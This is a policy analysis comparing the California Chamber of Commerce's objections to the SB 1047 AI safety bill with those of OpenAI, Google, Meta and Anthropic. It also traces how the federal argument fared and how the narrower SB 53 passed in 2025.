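CalChamber's most general objection was that SB 1047 regulated the development of AI instead of its uses, and this objection lay behind its claim that no amendment could fix the bill. The legislature could have resolved several of its specific complaints by deleting the know-your-customer requirement, limiting the crimes that counted towards critical harm, and letting the agency change the cost threshold. But every version of the bill made developers take precautions before they trained or released a model. Removing those duties and punishing only harmful uses would have made it a different bill, so the August amendments had little chance of winning CalChamber over.

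The strength of the objection depends on the harm. With fraud or discrimination, it is usually possible to wait until someone misuses a system and then punish that person. With a biological weapon that causes mass casualties, punishment comes too late, and it may not deter someone prepared to carry out such an attack. The developer is one of the few parties able to prevent that harm. But rules on development also burden the many harmless uses of the same model, which was part of Newsom's complaint.

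CalChamber did not apply the distinction consistently. In its veto request, it said that many of its members had supported the 2023 White House executive order, which also regulated development by requiring companies to share safety test results. CalChamber offered to support "something similar" in California through an executive order or a 2025 bill, perhaps building on safety standards from the U.S. AI Safety Institute. After the veto, it added that new rules should have clear definitions, match national standards and draw on the advice of computer scientists, and that the state should enforce existing laws against harmful uses of AI.

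CalChamber restated its position in January 2025 in an issue guide, *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI*, which names Daylami as the staff contact. The guide repeats the three groups of objections almost word for word, including the phishing example and the outdated quotation about deploying a model. CalChamber also complained that the bill had been "a moving target" whose constant changes made its full impact hard to analyse. That complaint is fair, since the bill had ten amended versions in five months, although the text had not changed since August.

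In the guide, CalChamber offered to support "reasonable safety frameworks" that did not regulate AI systems or models themselves, but might require certain best practices, prohibit certain applications and punish bad actors. It was also open to voluntary commitments, through an executive order or a bill, and promised to take part in the work of the expert group Newsom had set up on the day of the veto. It did not specify which practices the state should require, which companies would have to follow them or who would enforce them. These details matter because a duty to follow best practices when testing a model before release would be hard to distinguish from the regulation of development that CalChamber opposed.

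## How its reasoning compared with that of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic reached opposite conclusions about SB 1047 in letters they wrote on 21 August 2024, six days after the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the amended bill. Google and Meta had written before the amendments, so their letters cover their objections to the earlier bill but not their views on the changes.

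### OpenAI's letter of 21 August

In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill mainly because it was state legislation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were a matter of national security, and that the expertise to manage them lay in federal bodies such as NIST, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies. He added that if states competed with the federal government for the few available experts, both would have too few. Kwon also wanted a single set of national rules to help the United States stay ahead of China, and warned that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

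CalChamber used several of the same arguments as OpenAI. In its veto request, CalChamber (2024) called AI safety a global issue that needed federal solutions, and warned that the bill would help other countries dominate AI. It did not make OpenAI's point about scarce experts. That point is stronger than a general appeal to consistency, because the problem would arise even if state and federal rules matched.

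Kwon did not mention the amendments, and some of the support he cited predated them. He quoted a letter of 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), in which Representative Zoe Lofgren warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. He also cited a veto request that eight California members of Congress sent on 15 August, before the committee vote. Lofgren wrote again on 19 August and credited the changes, but Kwon did not refer to that letter.

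Wiener replied the same day that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. This was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the Attorney General's enforcement role and the Board of Frontier Models only to argue that such work belonged to the federal government. Unlike CalChamber, he did not call any particular duty unworkable.

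IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports that Wiener agreed Congress would ideally handle the issue, so he and OpenAI differed mainly over whether to wait for Congress to act. Fortune (2024) reported that he called the prediction that companies would leave California a "tired argument" and repeated his point from June that a company could not escape the bill by moving. That point does not address Lofgren's warning that companies might stop releasing models in the state.

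OpenAI supported some state regulation of AI. *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, a commentary by a supporter of SB 1047, pointed out that the company was backing AB 3211, a California bill to require labels on AI-generated content. Kwon's letter had said that states could legislate on deepfakes and bias in hiring, so this support was compatible with OpenAI's national security argument. It fits less well with the objection to a patchwork of state laws, since a California labelling rule would affect products sold nationwide. The commentary also asked whether OpenAI would support an identical federal bill, a question that Kwon's letter leaves open.

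### Google's and Meta's earlier letters

Google told lawmakers that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Nidumolu's Reuters report, *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*, attributes a similar warning to Meta. CalChamber predicted much the same for the state's economy. Wiener replied, The Markup also reported, that technology companies had predicted an exodus over California's 2018 privacy law and it had not happened. The precedent is useful but limited, because a privacy law does not restrict which products a company may release.

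Meta's objections were more specific. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, sent Wiener a five-page letter in June, which the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes. Sherman supported the goal of safe development but made three complaints:

- No benchmarks existed for the kind of safety testing the bill required, so developers would have to meet "standards that don't exist".
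- The bill placed unrealistic obligations on open-source providers.
- It would discourage open releases that small businesses and startups relied on to compete.

The complaint about benchmarks was partly justified for the June bill, which would have required developers to name specific tests before training. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in its June analysis that the required risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. The August change to the timing of tests reduced the problem, but developers would still have had to test for catastrophic risks before experts had agreed on how to do it.

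Wiener told Meta that the bill did not cover startups or ban open-source releases. Both statements were broadly true, but Sherman was describing an indirect effect, in which large developers stop publishing models and smaller companies lose access to them. CalChamber made the same argument. Meta also had more at stake here than OpenAI because its Llama models were free for anyone to download and had been downloaded more than 300 million times by August.

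Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, said in the week before the amendments that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", the Los Angeles Times reported. Meta then declined to discuss the amendments. CalChamber made a similar claim, that the bill was "broken at its core", but it did so with the amended text available. The AI Alliance, an industry group that Meta and IBM had launched, later said that its concerns from May remained, including the burden on open-source development. That statement is the closest to a Meta position on the final bill, although the Alliance also spoke for many other members.

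### Anthropic's letter of 21 August

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom about the amended bill on the same day OpenAI wrote to Wiener. Anthropic (2024) described the bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said its benefits likely outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain of this. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the letter was not an endorsement.

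*SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* called "halfway" too low and estimated that Anthropic got at least 75 percent of what it wanted, weighted by importance. That estimate depends on the weights. Anthropic had objected most strongly to pre-harm enforcement, and it got only part of what it had asked for on that issue in July.

Amodei thought companies like Anthropic could manage the burden of the bill, and that it would largely exempt smaller ones. This is evidence against CalChamber's prediction of a "potentially devastating impact", because Anthropic would have had to comply. But Anthropic, like Google and OpenAI, already had a safety protocol, so complying would have been less work for Anthropic than for a developer without one.

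Like CalChamber, Anthropic disliked the know-your-customer requirement. It still objected to the time allowed for reporting incidents, the whistleblower provisions and the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred. CalChamber treated the duties on cloud providers as one reason for a veto, but Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thought the remaining burdens were "likely to be manageable" if the state applied the law judiciously.

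CalChamber and Anthropic disagreed more deeply about liability for what others do with a model. CalChamber wanted the law to hold the person who misuses a model responsible. Amodei argued that developers' own precautions could greatly reduce misuse by others, and that developers should therefore share responsibility for risks they could foresee. The bill tied a developer's liability to the quality of its safety protocol, so a good protocol would strengthen a developer's position in court, giving every developer a reason to write one. Neither side offered evidence of how much developers would change their behaviour, but Anthropic explained how liability could prevent harm, while CalChamber discussed only its drawbacks.

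Anthropic also disagreed with CalChamber about urgency. Amodei wrote that serious misuse of AI in biology or cyberattacks might be possible within one to three years, whereas CalChamber said the threats did not appear imminent. He accepted that federal regulation might be best in theory but doubted Congress would act soon enough. He suggested that California could meanwhile draw on guidance from NIST's AI Safety Institute. That partly answers OpenAI's point about scarce experts, because the state would not have to develop all the expertise itself.

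Amodei conceded one point to the bill's opponents. He thought SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters underrated the danger of burdensome or illogical rules until very late in the process.

### The five positions compared

| | CalChamber | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of letter | 6 September | 21 August | Before the amendments | June | 21 August |
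| Federal primacy | Federal rules should come first | Its main argument | Not reported | Not reported | Better in theory, but Congress too slow |
| Liability for others' misuse | Should fall on the person who misuses the model | Not discussed | Not reported | Would deter developers from open releases | A useful incentive |
| Open source | Bill would foreclose open release of large models | A matter for federal policy | Not reported | "Unrealistic obligations" | Not discussed |
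| Cloud duties | Intrusive, and would drive customers abroad | Not discussed | Not reported | Not reported | Objected, but thought them manageable |
| Credit for the amendments | Changes "at the edges" | None | Wrote too early | Declined to discuss them | "Substantially improved" |
| A revised bill | Open to a different measure in 2025 | Open to state laws on other AI issues | Not reported | Called the bill hard to fix | Benefits of the amended bill likely outweighed costs |

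CalChamber combined OpenAI's argument about the federal government's role, Meta's about open source and Anthropic's about cloud customers. This breadth suits an association with many kinds of members. It also made CalChamber harder to satisfy, since an amendment that resolved one company's complaint left the others' unresolved.

### How independent the opponents were

CalChamber told Newsom that the bill had drawn objections from "the widest range of stakeholders" ever to unite over a single AI bill. Some of those stakeholders were connected. Google and Meta belonged to TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, both of which signed CalChamber's veto request. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also lobbied against the bill directly, according to KQED, and OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring. An association's members may not agree with everything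 in its letters, but agreement between CalChamber and these companies is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organizations would be.

Critics with different interests shared two of CalChamber's complaints. IAPP reports that Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which promote open-source AI, told Wiener that the bill's definitions were vague and that its computing thresholds would become obsolete. Anthropic's investors included Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both of which ran large cloud businesses of the kind that the know-your-customer requirement would have covered. Anthropic nevertheless accepted that requirement as part of a bill it thought worthwhile overall.

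### Critics who gave the amendments more credit

Lofgren and her fellow California Democrat Anna Eshoo opposed the amended bill in their letter of 19 August, which House Science Committee Democrats published. But they told the Assembly speaker that Wiener had made "great improvements", singled out the new public reporting requirements, and supported the whistleblower protections.

Their remaining objections overlapped with those of CalChamber and Meta. They thought the science of AI safety was too immature to support such a restrictive law and that developers would respond to it by keeping their models closed. They added that a model published in another state would still reach California over the internet, so it would be better to control the physical materials needed to make weapons. They wanted California to defer to Congress on AI safety, although they had defended the state's privacy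 and clean-air laws against federal preemption.

On 27 August, eight groups including NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group asked Newsom to veto the bill. Their letter, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), acknowledged that the bill's supporters had adopted several amendments "in good faith". The groups then raised CalChamber's central objection, that the bill regulated development instead of misuse, in almost the same terms. They also complained that the amended bill had reduced CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers, to a feasibility study.

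The Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed both this letter and CalChamber's veto request ten days later. Opponents could therefore acknowledge the amendments without weakening their case for a veto, but CalChamber chose more dismissive wording.

### What became of the federal argument

CalChamber had argued since March that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety. In its floor alert, CalChamber cited draft guidance that NIST had released in July 2024 under the White House executive order of October 2023. OpenAI cited the same order and endorsed three bills in Congress. As OpenAI described them, the bills would have supported the AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and funded AI education, but none would have required a developer to take precautions before releasing a dangerous model.

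President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, less than five months after CalChamber asked for the veto. Wiener had already pointed out that the Republican Party's platform promised to repeal the order, The Markup reported on 12 August 2024. CalChamber knew that the election might change federal policy, but urged Newsom not to let "unknown outcomes of upcoming elections" hurry him, because California could still act the following year.

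As of early December 2026, none of the three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer. None of them would override stronger state laws, so passing one would not guarantee the single national standard that CalChamber and OpenAI wanted.

More than two years after the letters, Amodei's doubt about Congress looks more justified than CalChamber's confidence in federal action. This weakens the argument that California could safely leave the problem to the federal government, although it does not prove that state regulation is better than federal regulation, which neither Amodei nor Wiener claimed. CalChamber was right, however, that a veto would not stop the state from acting in 2025.

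### SB 53 in 2025

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill on the subject, SB 53, into law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047. The law relies mainly on transparency. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but the state does not prescribe the framework's standards.

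| Provision | Final SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Models above 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Know-your-customer requirement | Yes | No |
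| Annual outside audits | Yes | No |
| Time to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million |

Anthropic supported SB 53. The new law met three of the requests Anthropic had made in July 2024 that SB 1047 had not met: it has no know-your-customer requirement, allows 15 days to report most incidents, and has no open-ended category of "other grave harms".

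SB 53 also left out much of what CalChamber had attacked in SB 1047, yet CalChamber did not support it. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed CalChamber and a coalition of technology associations as opposed unless the bill was amended. Wiener then narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. He dropped a plan for outside audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and barred local governments from making their own rules for frontier models.

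CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association still had the same position on 11 September. The committee's staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments, which had appeared the week before. The staff attributed the changes to opponents in general, without identifying which ones CalChamber had requested.

CalChamber's position later softened. It had said that no amendment could fix SB 1047, but its opposition to SB 53 was conditional. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, its ally in 2024, opposed SB 53 outright. Like SB 1047, SB 53 placed duties on developers instead of on people who misuse their models, so CalChamber would have had reason to reject it outright too if its objection to regulating "the technology itself" had been absolute. Its different responses to the two bills suggest that it cared at least as much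 about how heavy the duties were as about who bore them.

Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as writing into law the voluntary safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made. CalChamber had praised such commitments in 2024 and said many of its members had supported them. A company can make a voluntary promise and object to penalties for breaking it without contradicting itself. But CalChamber asked for further changes to the 2025 bill it had offered to consider.
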